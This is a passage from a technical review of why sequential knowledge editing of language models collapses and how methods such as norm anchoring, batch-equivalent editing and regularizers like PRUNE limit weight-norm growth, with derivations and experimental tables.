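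*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* calls REVIVE robust to the choice of the threshold τ. That is fair for low values of τ, but generalization is not robust across the whole range. Small differences mean little in any case, because the paper reports a ZsRE efficacy of 88.9 in one table and 83.9 in another for MEMIT with REVIVE on GPT-J, apparently at the same threshold of 0.1.

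Liu and colleagues also varied SPHERE's η and α, using MEMIT on Llama-3-8B. Every combination improved on plain MEMIT after 3,000 edits, though by varying amounts. Since plain MEMIT does badly over runs of that length, this shows that some protection helps more than it harms, but not that the protected directions are unnecessary for storing new facts.

Some damage also seems to arise outside the dominant directions. In a separate test of 3,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit with REVIVE scored 64.4 on CounterFact locality, while DeltaEdit, an extension of AlphaEdit that keeps new updates perpendicular to earlier ones, scored 78.7. DeltaEdit scored lower on generalization (83.2 compared with 93.5), but it preserved related facts better by limiting interference between edits rather than protecting the spectrum of W.

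## The view that growing target values drive the growth, and norm anchoring

Most of the methods described so far act on an update after the base editor has chosen its target value. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also released as *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, argues that the growth starts with the target value. According to the paper, a weight matrix with a larger norm leads the search to target values with larger norms, and writing those values increases the matrix's norm further. Shrinking the updates does not remove this feedback loop.

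*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* attributed degradation to activations that the search pushes too far and to the growing norm of the matrix. Liu and colleagues treat these as parts of one process, which they propose to stop by giving every target value the same length.

### An exact formula for the norm

Their analysis takes C = I in ROME's formula. Edit n then adds ΔW = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ/‖k‖², where v_old = W_{n−1}k. The squared Frobenius norm of the new matrix is

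‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + ‖ΔW‖² + 2⟨W_{n−1}, ΔW⟩

where the angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. For this rank-one update, the second term equals ‖v_new − v_old‖²/‖k‖². The third equals 2(v_new − v_old)ᵀv_old/‖k‖², because W_{n−1}k is v_old. Expanding both terms and canceling gives

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

This is exact. The edit replaces the matrix's component along k, so the matrix's norm rises if the target is longer than the old output and falls if it is shorter. In the opening 2×2 example, the first edit changed the output from (2, 1), with a squared length of 5, to (2, 3), with a squared length of 13. The key's squared length was 2, so the squared norm rose from 5 to 5 + (13 − 5)/2 = 9.

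### From the formula to exponential growth

To find out how fast the norm grows, Liu and colleagues measured keys and values at checkpoints during sequential runs. The length of the keys hardly changed, so they treat 1/‖k‖² as a constant K. The average squared lengths of the values rose roughly linearly with the squared norm of the matrix:

‖v_new‖² ≈ s_new‖W‖² + b_new

‖v_old‖² ≈ s_old‖W‖² + b_old

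The slope was steeper for the new values (s_new > s_old > 0). If x_n is the expected squared norm after n edits, substituting both lines into the formula gives

x_n ≈ x_{n−1} + K[(s_new − s_old)x_{n−1} + b_new − b_old]

With R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old) and α = (b_new − b_old)/(s_new − s_old), this becomes x_n + α ≈ R(x_{n−1} + α), and therefore

x_n ≈ Rⁿx_0 + α(Rⁿ − 1)

If targets are, from the beginning, longer than the outputs they replace, R is greater than 1 and the squared norm grows exponentially. For example, if α is zero and R is 1.002, the squared norm doubles about every 347 edits (ln 2/ln 1.002 ≈ 347) and is 54 times its original value after 2,000 edits.

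Liu and colleagues found that the logarithm of ‖W_n‖/‖W_0‖ rose almost linearly with the number of edits on Llama-3 and GPT-J, as it would under exponential growth. The GPT-J measurements in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* imply that the squared norm grew by an average factor of about 1.001 per fact, but this average comes from only a start and an end value, which don't determine the shape of the curve between them.

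The fitted lines don't explain why the new values lengthen faster than the old ones. The search starts from v_old and adds a correction Δ, so ‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖² = ‖Δ‖² + 2Δᵀv_old. If Δ had a constant length and pointed in no particular direction relative to v_old, each edit would add about the same amount to the squared norm, which would grow linearly. Exponential growth requires corrections that get longer as the matrix's norm grows or that align with v_old. Normalization in later blocks could plausibly lengthen the corrections. When the edited layer's output is already long, a correction of fixed length changes the direction of the residual stream less, so the search needs a longer correction to change the prediction.

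The rival analysis in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, by Liu and colleagues (a different group), depends on the same point. They assume that corrections never exceed a fixed length, and derive an upper bound on the norm that rises only linearly for editors that ignore earlier edits. But they also observe explosive growth near collapse, and explain it by conceding that the maximum length can rise with the weights. If it rises in proportion to the norm, each edit multiplies the bound by a constant factor, so the bound grows exponentially instead of linearly.

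The loop would also explain why trimming updates helps only for a while. Suppose all the growth comes from the ‖Δ‖² term and a regularizer halves every update. Each edit then adds a quarter as much to the squared norm, so R falls from 1.002 to 1.0005. The doubling time rises from 347 edits to about 1,387, but the growth is still exponential. In the experiments, norms rose rapidly before collapse with PRUNE and RECT, as they did with plain MEMIT.

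### Norm-Anchor Scaling

Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS) fits between the search for the target value and the weight update:

1. Before any editing, find target values for 1,000 random facts on the original model. The anchor τ is the square root of their average squared length.
2. For each edit, let the base editor find its target value v̂ on the current model.
3. Replace v̂ with τv̂/‖v̂‖, which has the same direction and length τ, and compute the update from it.

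The anchor is about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-J. Only a few facts are needed to estimate it. On Llama-3-8B, the average was 5.298 with 100 pilot edits and 5.322 with 2,000. The rescaling itself adds almost no time. It lengthens targets shorter than τ as well as shortening longer ones.

With every target at length τ, the slope s_new is zero and b_new is τ². The recursion becomes

x_n ≈ (1 − Ks_old)x_{n−1} + K(τ² − b_old)

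Setting x_n equal to x_{n−1} gives the fixed point

x* = (τ² − b_old)/s_old

As the matrix grows, the old outputs get longer while the new ones stay at τ. At x*, an average edit removes as much as it adds. Each edit multiplies the distance from x* by 1 − Ks_old, and Ks_old lay between 0 and 1 in the experiments, so the distance shrinks.

Suppose x_0 = 100, K = 0.01, s_new = 0.4 and s_old = 0.2, with both intercepts at zero. On the unedited matrix, τ² = 0.4 × 100 = 40, so x* = 40/0.2 = 200.

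| Edits | Squared norm without NAS | Squared norm with NAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 347 | 200 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 737 | 186 |
| 2,000 | 5,438 | 198 |

Under NAS, the norm of the matrix still grows because targets are longer than old outputs even on the unedited model, but it levels off above its original value.

Liu and colleagues also compared the edited layer's outputs for 1,000 prompts about facts outside the edit stream. After 500 edits without NAS, the outputs had spread out and moved far from their original distribution, while with NAS they stayed close to it. Bounding the norm did not make every editor stable, however. On Llama-3-8B, NAS delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500 but did not prevent it.

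An earlier method breaks the feedback loop at a different point. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, noticed that models degraded badly over many rounds when the search for target values used the already edited weights. Their method, "weights rewinding", keeps a copy of the original output projections and uses it for every search, so both the direction and the length of a target come from the unedited model. NAS takes only the length from the unedited model. This lets the search adapt the target's direction to the changes made by earlier edits, but also exposes the search to damage from those edits.

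### Single edits with and without the anchor

NAS might last longer simply because it writes weaker edits. To test this, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. They also looked separately at the quarter of the edits whose targets NAS shortened most. Each table cell gives the score without NAS, then with it.

| Editor and edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
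|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, all | 98.2 / 98.2 | 80.3 / 82.1 | 88.7 / 88.6 |
| AlphaEdit, all | 98.0 / 99.0 | 81.0 / 83.9 | 86.7 / 86.6 |
| MEMIT, most shortened quarter | 100.0 / 99.2 | 90.8 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 89.0 |
| AlphaEdit, most shortened quarter | 99.2 / 99.2 | 88.4 / 88.4 | 86.5 / 87.1 |

Across all edits, NAS slightly improved generalization. The only visible loss was MEMIT's drop of 2.8 points, or about 14 of 500 paraphrases, on the quarter of edits whose targets were shortened most. Without NAS, both editors generalized better on this quarter than on the full set, although Liu and colleagues call it the hard subset. Long targets seem to make edits stronger, and shortening them seems to weaken the edits slightly.

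By subtraction, MEMIT's generalization on the other three quarters must have risen from 76.8 to 80.1. Some of their targets were shorter than τ, so NAS probably strengthened those edits by lengthening the targets.

The test is mild, however, because target lengths don't vary much on the unedited model. In a separate pilot sample, the longest quarter gave an anchor of 5.79 compared with the usual 5.32, which suggests that NAS shortened the "most shortened" targets by only about 8%. The correction may be much larger late in a long run, and testing single edits on a fresh model doesn't measure how much harm a larger correction does.

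A sequential test on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts, gives some evidence that anchoring does more than weaken edits. After 100 edits, accuracy was 16.7% with AlphaEdit plus NAS and 16.2% with AlphaEdit alone. After 3,000 edits, it was 17.5% with NAS and almost zero without it. If anchoring only weakened edits, accuracy with NAS should already have been lower than without it after 100 edits.

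### Wrong anchors and reordered edits

Liu and colleagues next estimated τ from deliberately unrepresentative facts and made 4,000 CounterFact edits with each anchor.

| Facts used for the anchor | τ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest 10% | 4.64 | 83.79 |
| Shortest 25% | 4.82 | 83.88 |
| Random sample | 5.32 | 83.44 |
| Longest 25% | 5.79 | 82.98 |
| Longest 10% | 5.95 | 83.07 |

The score varies by less than a point, even though the largest anchor is 28% larger than the smallest. Holding the length constant evidently matters more than the exact length. But all five anchors come from ordinary targets on the original model, so the test doesn't show how low τ could be set before edits start to fail.

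In a second check, they sorted the first 4,000 CounterFact edits by the size of MEMIT's update on the original model, a stand-in for difficulty. They compared the usual order with smallest-first and largest-first orders.

| Editor and checkpoint | Usual order | Small first | Large first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 1,500 edits | 81.8 | 82.8 | 54.7 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS, 1,500 edits | 86.3 | 84.9 | 87.7 |
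| MEMIT, 300 edits | 85.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| MEMIT with NAS, 300 edits | 90.6 | 90.8 | 90.9 |

Without NAS, models collapsed much sooner when the large updates came first. The loop would cause this, because early growth lengthens all later targets. It could also be simply that, at 1,500 edits, these models had received only large updates. The models had not all received the same facts until 4,000 edits. At that point, AlphaEdit scored between 50 and 53 in every order without NAS, which is the level of a collapsed model, and between 82 and 84 with NAS.

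The protection has limits. MEMIT with NAS scored 80.3 after 1,000 edits in the usual order but 68.6 with the large updates first.

### How much rests on the fitted lines

The norm formula is proved, while the exponential growth and the fixed point also depend on measurements. The matrix and the target values both grow with the number of edits, so a linear relationship between them doesn't show that growth in one causes growth in the other. The success of NAS in holding the norm down doesn't show this either, because the formula implies that fixing the length of v_new would restrain the norm regardless of why the targets had grown longer. A more direct test would scale up the matrix of an unedited model and measure whether the search returns longer targets, but Liu and colleagues report no such experiment.

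The case for NAS is stronger than the case for the loop because part of its guarantee doesn't depend on any fit. An edit can add at most τ²/‖k‖² to the squared norm, and it adds that much only if the matrix's old output for the new key is zero. In the illustration above, the limit is 0.4 per edit, so 2,000 edits could raise the squared norm from 100 to at most 900. Anchoring therefore rules out exponential growth under C = I, as long as keys don't become very short. The fixed point, however, depends on old outputs lengthening with the matrix as measured.

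Liu and colleagues obtain the same recursion for the norm of WC^{1/2} when C is estimated from text, with kᵀC⁻¹k in place of ‖k‖², and find that the linear relations still hold. But the squared norm of WC^{1/2} is the average squared length of W's outputs for ordinary keys. Suppose ordinary keys have an average squared component of 0.0001 along some axis, and W has an entry of 100 in the corresponding column. That entry adds 10,000 to ‖W‖² but only 1 to the squared norm of WC^{1/2}. So with this C, the argument bounds the outputs for ordinary text, but the weights can still grow along directions where ordinary keys have small components.

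The recursion also describes one matrix that receives exact rank-one updates. Most of the evidence for NAS comes from MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which spread each correction over several layers and meet their targets only approximately. For these editors, the derivation gives a reason why anchoring might work but does not guarantee that it will.

### One length for every fact

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed anchor may work poorly for some facts, particularly if difficulty varies or the kind of edit changes over time, and suggest adapting the length to each edit. NAS scales the whole target, including the original value v_old. If v_old is (8, 0) and the search adds (0, 6), the target is (8, 6), with a length of 10. Scaling it to an anchor length of 5 gives (4, 3). This halves both the component the search added and the old one, which may encode other information about the subject.

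NAS differs from a cap on the update, which limits the distance between the old and new outputs. Take a key of length 1 whose output is (5, 0), with τ = 5. An edit to (−5, 0) requires an update of norm 10, which a tight cap would forbid, but NAS permits it and the norm of the matrix doesn't change. An edit to (5.1, 0) requires an update of only 0.1, which the cap would allow. A hundred such steps would take the output to (15, 0), whereas NAS would return each target to a length of 5. The clamp in the released ROME and MEMIT code allows the same gradual growth as the cap, while τ stays at the value set from the unedited model.

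## The view that editors ignore earlier edits, and updates equivalent to one batch

Norm anchoring changes the target values but not the calculation that writes them into the matrix. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, by Liu and colleagues (the group behind GEdit), attributes the problem to that calculation. At each step, an editor such as MEMIT balances the new facts against the ordinary keys but leaves out the facts from earlier steps, so nothing protects them. Solving for all the facts together avoids this, which would explain why batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits in their comparison. Liu and colleagues show that a sequential editor can reach the same weights as a batch editor after every step.

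### Three ways to treat earlier edits

Liu and colleagues sort editors into three classes by how much of the editing history each step uses. In all three, an edit with key k adds a correction times kᵀM⁻¹ to the weight matrix, where M records which key directions need protection.

A history-agnostic editor, such as ROME or MEMIT, builds M from only the ordinary keys K_0 and the new key. A history-regularized editor also adds the keys of all earlier edits, which makes the update smaller along the directions those edits used. Under this classification, AlphaEdit is history-regularized because it includes past keys as well as its projection. A batch-equivalent editor uses the same M as a history-regularized editor and chooses the correction so that the new matrix solves one batch problem over all the facts so far.

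### Deriving the batch-equivalent update

Take MEMIT's objective with a weight λ on the ordinary keys. For the first j edits, the best accumulated update Δ_j minimizes

‖(W_0 + Δ)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔK_0‖²

where the columns of K and V are the keys and target values of those edits. The solution is Δ_j = B_jA_j⁻¹, with

A_j = λK_0K_0ᵀ + Σ k_ik_iᵀ and B_j = Σ r_ik_iᵀ

The residual r_i = v_i − W_0k_i is the correction that fact i needs relative to the original matrix.

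The next edit, with key k, target v and residual r, adds kkᵀ to A_j and rkᵀ to B_j. Since B_j = Δ_jA_j = Δ_j(A_{j+1} − kkᵀ), the new solution is

Δ_{j+1} = (Δ_jA_{j+1} − Δ_jkkᵀ + rkᵀ)A_{j+1}⁻¹ = Δ_j + (r − Δ_jk)kᵀA_{j+1}⁻¹

The term r − Δ_jk equals v − W_jk, the gap between the target and the current output, so

W_{j+1} = W_j + (v − W_jk)kᵀA_{j+1}⁻¹

Statisticians use the same recursion, called recursive least squares, to update a regression as data arrive. The editor needs to store only the cached matrix A_j or its inverse, not the earlier facts, and the matrix stays the same size however many edits it covers. For Llama-3-8B, the matrix takes about 0.8 GB per edited layer, and ordinary editors already keep one of that size for K_0K_0ᵀ.

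A one-entry matrix shows how the batch-equivalent rule differs from the history-agnostic rule. Let W_0 = 1 and λK_0K_0ᵀ = 1. The first edit has key 1 and target output 4. The gap is 3 and A_1 = 1 + 1 = 2, so both rules add 3/2 and give W_1 = 2.5. The second edit has key 2 and target output 2. The original matrix already produced this output, but the first edit raised it to 5, so the gap is −3. The history-agnostic rule divides by 1 + 4 = 5, so it adds −3 × 2/5 = −1.2 and ends at 1.3. The batch-equivalent rule divides by A_2 = 2 + 4 = 6, so it adds −3 × 2/6 = −1 and ends at 1.5.

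If the two edits arrive in the opposite order, the history-agnostic rule ends at 2.5 instead of 1.3, because the later edit always outweighs the earlier one. The batch-equivalent rule gives 1.5 in either order, the same as a single batch calculation.

### Bounds on the norm

Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of W_t after t edits for each class:

| Class | Upper bound on the norm | Growth |
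|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | ‖W_0‖ + C_r t/(2√λ_min) | Linear |
| History-regularized | ‖W_0‖ + (C_rC_k/α)(1 + log t) | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | ‖W_0‖ + C_rC_k/α | Constant |

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K_0K_0ᵀ. The bounds assume that no key is longer than C_k and no residual longer than C_r. They also assume that the keys use every input direction by at least α on average, so that the key matrix is invertible and its smallest eigenvalue after t edits is at least tα. A history-regularized step then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the sum of such steps grows like a logarithm. (A post-hoc regularizer leaves the growth rate of its base editor's bound unchanged.)

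The last assumption, the tα condition, can't hold at any point in the Llama-3-8B runs. The edited matrices have 14,336 input directions, and 10,000 edits supply at most 10,000 independent keys, so some directions get no edit keys. The ordinary keys still make A_t invertible, but they don't make its inverse shrink as edits accumulate.

The residuals matter even more. To show that the bounds are tight, the paper uses a one-entry matrix in which every edit has key 1 and the same residual. With W_0 = 1, an ordinary-key term of 1 and a residual of 3, this amounts to asking for an output of 4 again and again:

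| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularized | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,501 | 20.5 | 4.0 |

The first two rules overshoot because they keep adding a correction that the matrix no longer needs. But ROME and MEMIT measure the gap from the current output. With that gap, even the history-agnostic rule would give 2.5, then 3.25, and settle at 4. Linear growth in this example therefore requires targets that keep moving away as the matrix grows, which is the feedback loop that norm anchoring is meant to break. That fits Liu and colleagues' concession that residuals can lengthen near collapse. Leaving out history may start the damage, but these bounds don't show that it is enough to cause runaway growth.

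### MEMIT-BE over 10,000 single edits

MEMIT-BE, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, computes its keys and residuals from the original weights. Liu and colleagues used it to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen3-8B, one at a time. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

| Edits | Success | Generalization | Locality | MMLU | Norm, layer 4 | Norm, layer 8 |
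|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 | 191 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 193 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 | 214 |

The model doesn't collapse. Success declines slowly, as expected when a single least-squares solution must fit more and more facts. The MMLU scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests that the test used about 200 questions, so a loss of two points is within the noise. Nearly half of the paraphrases fail from the start, though generalization was much better on ZsRE, at 84.5% after 10,000 edits.

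The locality of 11.3% is probably low mostly because of the scoring, which requires the correct old answer to be the top prediction. The paper gives no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B. The nearest substitute is its test of GRACE and SERAC, two editors that store facts outside the model's weights. Both scored 21.6 on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits, while the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8. On GPT-J, they scored 12.0 and 12.5, and AlphaEdit scored 11.9. So low locality is normal on this test, and batch-equivalent editing lowers it only slightly on those two models. On Qwen3-8B, however, locality fell from 11.3 to 8.8, a loss of about a fifth, not counting any loss in the first 1,000 edits.

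The norm in layer 4 also rises by a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. It rises by 7 between 1,000 and 2,000 edits, by 11 between 2,000 and 4,000, and by 18 between 4,000 and 8,000. A logarithm would add the same amount with each doubling, so the norm grows faster than logarithmically over this range, despite the constant bound. One likely reason is the weight of 15,000 on the ordinary keys. In the repeated-edit example with an ordinary-key term of 15,000, the matrix would cover only 40% of the distance to its limit in 10,000 edits, and the run is too short to show the norm leveling off.

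The comparison with other editors is more persuasive. Editors that ignore earlier edits degraded within a few hundred edits, while the history-regularized version of MEMIT lasted until around 6,000, when the norm rose suddenly and performance fell sharply. When Liu and colleagues gradually raised the weight on past keys from zero to one half, editing lasted longer, as the missing-history view predicts.

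### AlphaEdit's place among the three classes

The derivation above shows that history-regularized and batch-equivalent editing differ little. Both use the same matrix A_{j+1}, and their updates are identical if the history-regularized editor computes its correction from the current weights. The history-regularized formula in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* instead computes the residual from the original weights.

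In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define AlphaEdit's residual on the current weights and prove that its accumulated update already equals the batch solution. They see this as the reason AlphaEdit lasts through more edits than its predecessors. But if AlphaEdit is equivalent to one batch update, its failure after about 2,000 single edits needs an explanation other than ignoring earlier edits.

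A batch solution depends on the quality of the targets it fits. AlphaEdit searches for targets on the edited model, where the target vectors can grow longer. MEMIT-BE finds them on the original model, as weights rewinding does, so stable targets, as well as its use of earlier edits, could contribute to its success. An appendix to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* provides some evidence that stable targets are not essential. When a multi-layer version of MEMIT-BE took its targets from the edited Qwen3-8B, 93.8% of 10,000 CounterFact edits succeeded, compared with 89.7% for targets from the original model.

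Wang and colleagues also show the effect of missing past keys. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, applying PRUNE or RECT to MEMIT's updates. Each cell gives efficacy, generalization and locality.

| Version of MEMIT | With PRUNE | With RECT |
|---|---|---|
| Without past keys | 56.3 / 53.9 / 48.2 | 60.4 / 58.4 / 46.8 |
| With past keys | 99.8 / 95.2 / 80.2 | 97.0 / 83.6 / 84.9 |
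| With past keys and error correction | 99.9 / 94.9 / 79.9 | 99.9 / 94.3 / 81.6 |

A model that collapses under a regularizer works with the same regularizer once the past keys are added. The error correction makes each new update compensate for what the regularizer removed from the last one. The correction hardly affects PRUNE, which has almost nothing to trim once the updates are stable. With RECT, it restores generalization but slightly reduces locality. Wang and colleagues conclude that stable editing doesn't need such regularizers, and their results support this for 20 updates.

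Another of their experiments complicates the idea that an editor must remember earlier edits. They required Llama-3 to retain only the latest edit and left all past keys out of the calculation. When AlphaEdit's projection was the only protection, the model produced gibberish, and its sentiment score fell from 0.831 to zero. They then restored the terms that AlphaEdit drops because its projection should make them zero. These terms pull the outputs for ordinary keys back to their original values at every step. With them restored, the sentiment score was 0.846, and the MMLU score was 0.548, down from 0.562 before editing.

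General abilities therefore survived without any record of earlier edits. The repaired rule corrects the drift those edits caused, and can also erase the edits themselves. Sequential MEMIT does neither, because it preserves the current matrix's outputs for ordinary keys, including errors from earlier edits. The danger seems to come from keeping old edits in the weights while leaving their effects out of the calculation.

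### Where exact equivalence breaks down

Rounding errors accumulate in the recursion. Liu and colleagues compared three implementations on Qwen3-8B in 32-bit precision. Updating both the inverse of A_j and the weights recursively gave a success rate of 81.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Recomputing the inverse at each step raised this to 88.2%. The third implementation, which stores A_j and B_j and recalculates the weights from W_0, was the only one to match the batch editor's 91.3%. The fully recursive version was the least accurate but the fastest, finishing 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 9 hours compared with 16 for MEMIT.

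The proof also requires each edited layer to have its own fixed keys and residuals, as in the main experiments. The guarantee fails in standard MEMIT, where a change to layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5, so the statistics stored for layer 5 become outdated. The method still works in that setting. The sequential version had 89.7% success with targets from the original model, slightly below the 92.1% for batch editing. Taking targets from the edited model gave better results than batch editing, particularly on ZsRE (98.3% compared with 91.3%).

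### Other ways to carry history forward

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor*, had already tried to adapt standard editors to sequential editing. Their method, SimIE, converts a base editor's update into an approximation of the update an ideal editor would have made. They prove that the result stays near-optimal or stable if one of their two assumptions fails, but that there is a trade-off between the two properties if both fail. Liu and colleagues point out that SimIE's version of A_j uses the identity matrix instead of K_0K_0ᵀ, so it protects earlier edits but not pretrained knowledge. In their test of 6,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, SimIE's success rate was zero on CounterFact and 74.8% on ZsRE, while MEMIT-BE reached 96.4% and 97.7%.

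*UltraEdit* (2025) may be a counterexample to the missing-history view. It reports stable performance over as many as 2 million edits without any external memory, using "lifelong normalization", which adapts the calculation as the model changes. *More Edits, More Stable* calls this normalization crucial to the stability of several recent editors. If the normalization keeps running statistics over the edits, it retains a compressed history, though much less than the full matrix of past keys. Long runs would then need some memory of what earlier edits did, but not an exact batch solution.

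## Does limiting each edit limit the accumulated change?

A batch-equivalent editor solves for the whole accumulated update at every step. Most regularizers instead trim, shrink or cap one update at a time, and the next edit starts from the resulting weights. How much this limits the accumulated change depends on what each limit is measured against and on the updates' relative directions.

### A cap of 0.1% per edit

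Suppose a cap limits the Frobenius norm of each update to 0.1% of the matrix's norm, and every edit uses its full allowance. The table gives the norm of the edited matrix as a multiple of the original norm. (Two matrices are perpendicular if the products of their matching entries add up to zero.)

| Direction of the updates | Cap relative to | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
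| Same direction as W_0 | Current norm | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| Same direction as W_0 | Original norm | 2 | 11 |
| Perpendicular to W_0 and to each other | Original norm | 1.0005 | 1.005 |

Suppose each edit changes the weights by 0.1% of a reference norm. If the reference is the current norm and every edit points in the same direction as the weights, each edit multiplies the norm by 1.001, so 10,000 edits multiply it by about 22,000. If the reference is the original norm, each of these edits adds the same amount, and 10,000 edits multiply the norm by 11. With the same reference, if the edits are perpendicular to the weights and to each other, Pythagoras' theorem gives a norm of √(1 + n × 0.001²) times the original after n edits, which is about 1.005 times after 10,000.

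A cap on each edit needs a fixed reference to rule out exponential growth. Norm anchoring has one, but the clamp in the released ROME and MEMIT code does not. Over these run lengths, though, the direction of the updates matters more than the choice of reference. If the updates are perpendicular, a cap relative to the current norm also lets the norm grow to only 1.005 times its original value after 10,000 edits.

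The norm of a matrix can change much less than the matrix itself. In the perpendicular case, the norm rises by only 0.5% over 10,000 edits, but the accumulated update reaches 10% of the original norm (0.001 × √10,000).

Real updates lie between these extremes, and even slight alignment can make their sum much larger. If n updates of size s have an average cosine similarity of c, their sum has a norm of s√(n + n(n − 1)c). With c = 0.01, the accumulated update after 10,000 edits is about 100% of the original norm, compared with 10% when c = 0. When C = I, the similarity of two ROME updates is the similarity of their keys times the similarity of their corrections, so a similarity of 0.1 for each would give c = 0.01.

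A Frobenius cap also only loosely limits growth in any single direction. If a matrix has 4,000 equal singular values and every edit uses its full 0.1% allowance to increase the same one, that value grows 64-fold in 1,000 edits, while the matrix's Frobenius norm rises by only 43%.

### The inherited growth bound

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues argue that a post-hoc regularizer inherits the growth bound of its base editor. They write all such methods as one rule:

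W_t = W_{t−1} + PR(Δ, α)

Here Δ is the base editor's update, PR is the regularizer, and α is its strength, from 0 (the update is unchanged) to 1 (the update is removed entirely). PR is assumed to be non-expansive, meaning it never increases the Frobenius norm of an update: ‖PR(Δ, α)‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖.

The proof is short. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W_0‖ + Σ‖PR(Δ_s, α)‖ ≤ ‖W_0‖ + Σ‖Δ_s‖

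where s runs over the edits so far. The last sum is the one that gave the base editors their bounds, which are linear in t for editors that ignore earlier edits and logarithmic for those that include past keys. Liu and colleagues conclude that post-hoc regularization preserves these bounds "without changing their respective growth rates".

This is true of the bounds, but the actual growth can be much slower. A regularizer that divided the s-th update by s² would satisfy the assumption. If every base update had a norm of 1, the norm of the accumulated update could never exceed 1.65, yet the theorem's bound would still be linear. Liu and colleagues show that the bound is tight, but only at α = 0, where the regularizer does nothing. At α = 1 the matrix never changes, yet the same linear bound holds.

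How the accumulated change actually grows depends on how the regularizer works. Halving every update halves the slope of linear growth but leaves it linear, as long as the base editor keeps producing updates of the same size. A filter such as REVIVE blocks all change along its protected directions, so the total keeps growing only if the base editor also produces changes in other directions. In the GPT-J experiment, REVIVE kept the norm far lower, which is consistent with the theorem but not predicted by it.

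The non-expansive assumption is also less general than Liu and colleagues suggest. It holds for RECT, which only sets entries to zero, and for SPHERE, which only weakens some directions. AdaEdit and PRUNE can both violate it, although Liu and colleagues list them too. PRUNE's logarithm increases some singular values when the original matrix has a small spectral norm.

AdaEdit can break it because it rescales the vectors it has trimmed. Take an update with two singular components, both with a singular value of 1. The input and output directions are both along (4, 3, 3) for the first component and along the perpendicular vector (3, −2, −2) for the second. The update's norm is √2, or about 1.41. If AdaEdit keeps only the largest entry of each vector and restores its length, all four vectors become (1, 0, 0). The two components are now identical, so the norm rises to 2. This may be rare in practice,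 but it means the proof does not cover AdaEdit.

The better evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion comes from their experiment adding RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE to a version of AlphaEdit without past keys. Each method extended the run by only a few hundred edits.

### Restraining the step or the sum

The rule W_t = W_{t−1} + PR(Δ, α) restrains each update separately, whereas PRUNE as published by Ma and colleagues restrains the sum of all updates since the original matrix. The upper bound still holds when each update is restrained separately, but it becomes very loose.

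PRUNE's logarithm turns exponential growth in a singular value of the accumulated update into linear growth, because each doubling raises the logarithm by the same amount. In the table's example, the largest singular value of W is 20, the base of PRUNE's logarithm is α = 1.2, and a singular value of the accumulated update starts at 20 and doubles every 500 edits.

| Edits | No restraint | PRUNE once, at the end | PRUNE every 500 edits |
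|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| 5,000 | 20,480 | 58.0 | 25.0 |
| 10,000 | about 21 million | 96.0 | 25.0 |

If PRUNE is applied only once, the restrained value rises by 3.8 for each doubling. When it is applied after every doubling, the value levels off at 25, because each doubling takes it to 50 and PRUNE brings it back. The value levels off for any fixed growth factor, since a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any straight line. Repeatedly restraining the sum therefore limits the total, although the limit applies to each singular value rather than to the whole matrix.

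The same formula would do almost nothing if applied to single steps, because individual updates are usually far below PRUNE's threshold. In the example above, a single step first exceeds the threshold of 20 after about 4,750 edits, when the accumulated singular value has reached 14,400.

Later studies that use PRUNE for comparison often don't specify which version they ran. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* describes it as limiting the singular values "of the update matrix", which could mean the update from a single edit or the sum of all updates. Liu and colleagues' general rule implies the single-edit version. Their running times at least show that they applied PRUNE more than once. Writing 10,000 single edits into Llama-3-8B took 28 hours with PRUNE and 16 with MEMIT. The 12-hour difference, or 4.3 seconds per edit, is far more than one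 decomposition at the end would need.

A low score for PRUNE in a later comparison may therefore mean either that restraining the accumulated update doesn't work or that the experiment used a per-step version that rarely had any effect.

### A fixed ball around the original weights

The simplest limit on the total keeps the edited matrix within a fixed distance of the original:

‖W_n − W_0‖ ≤ δ

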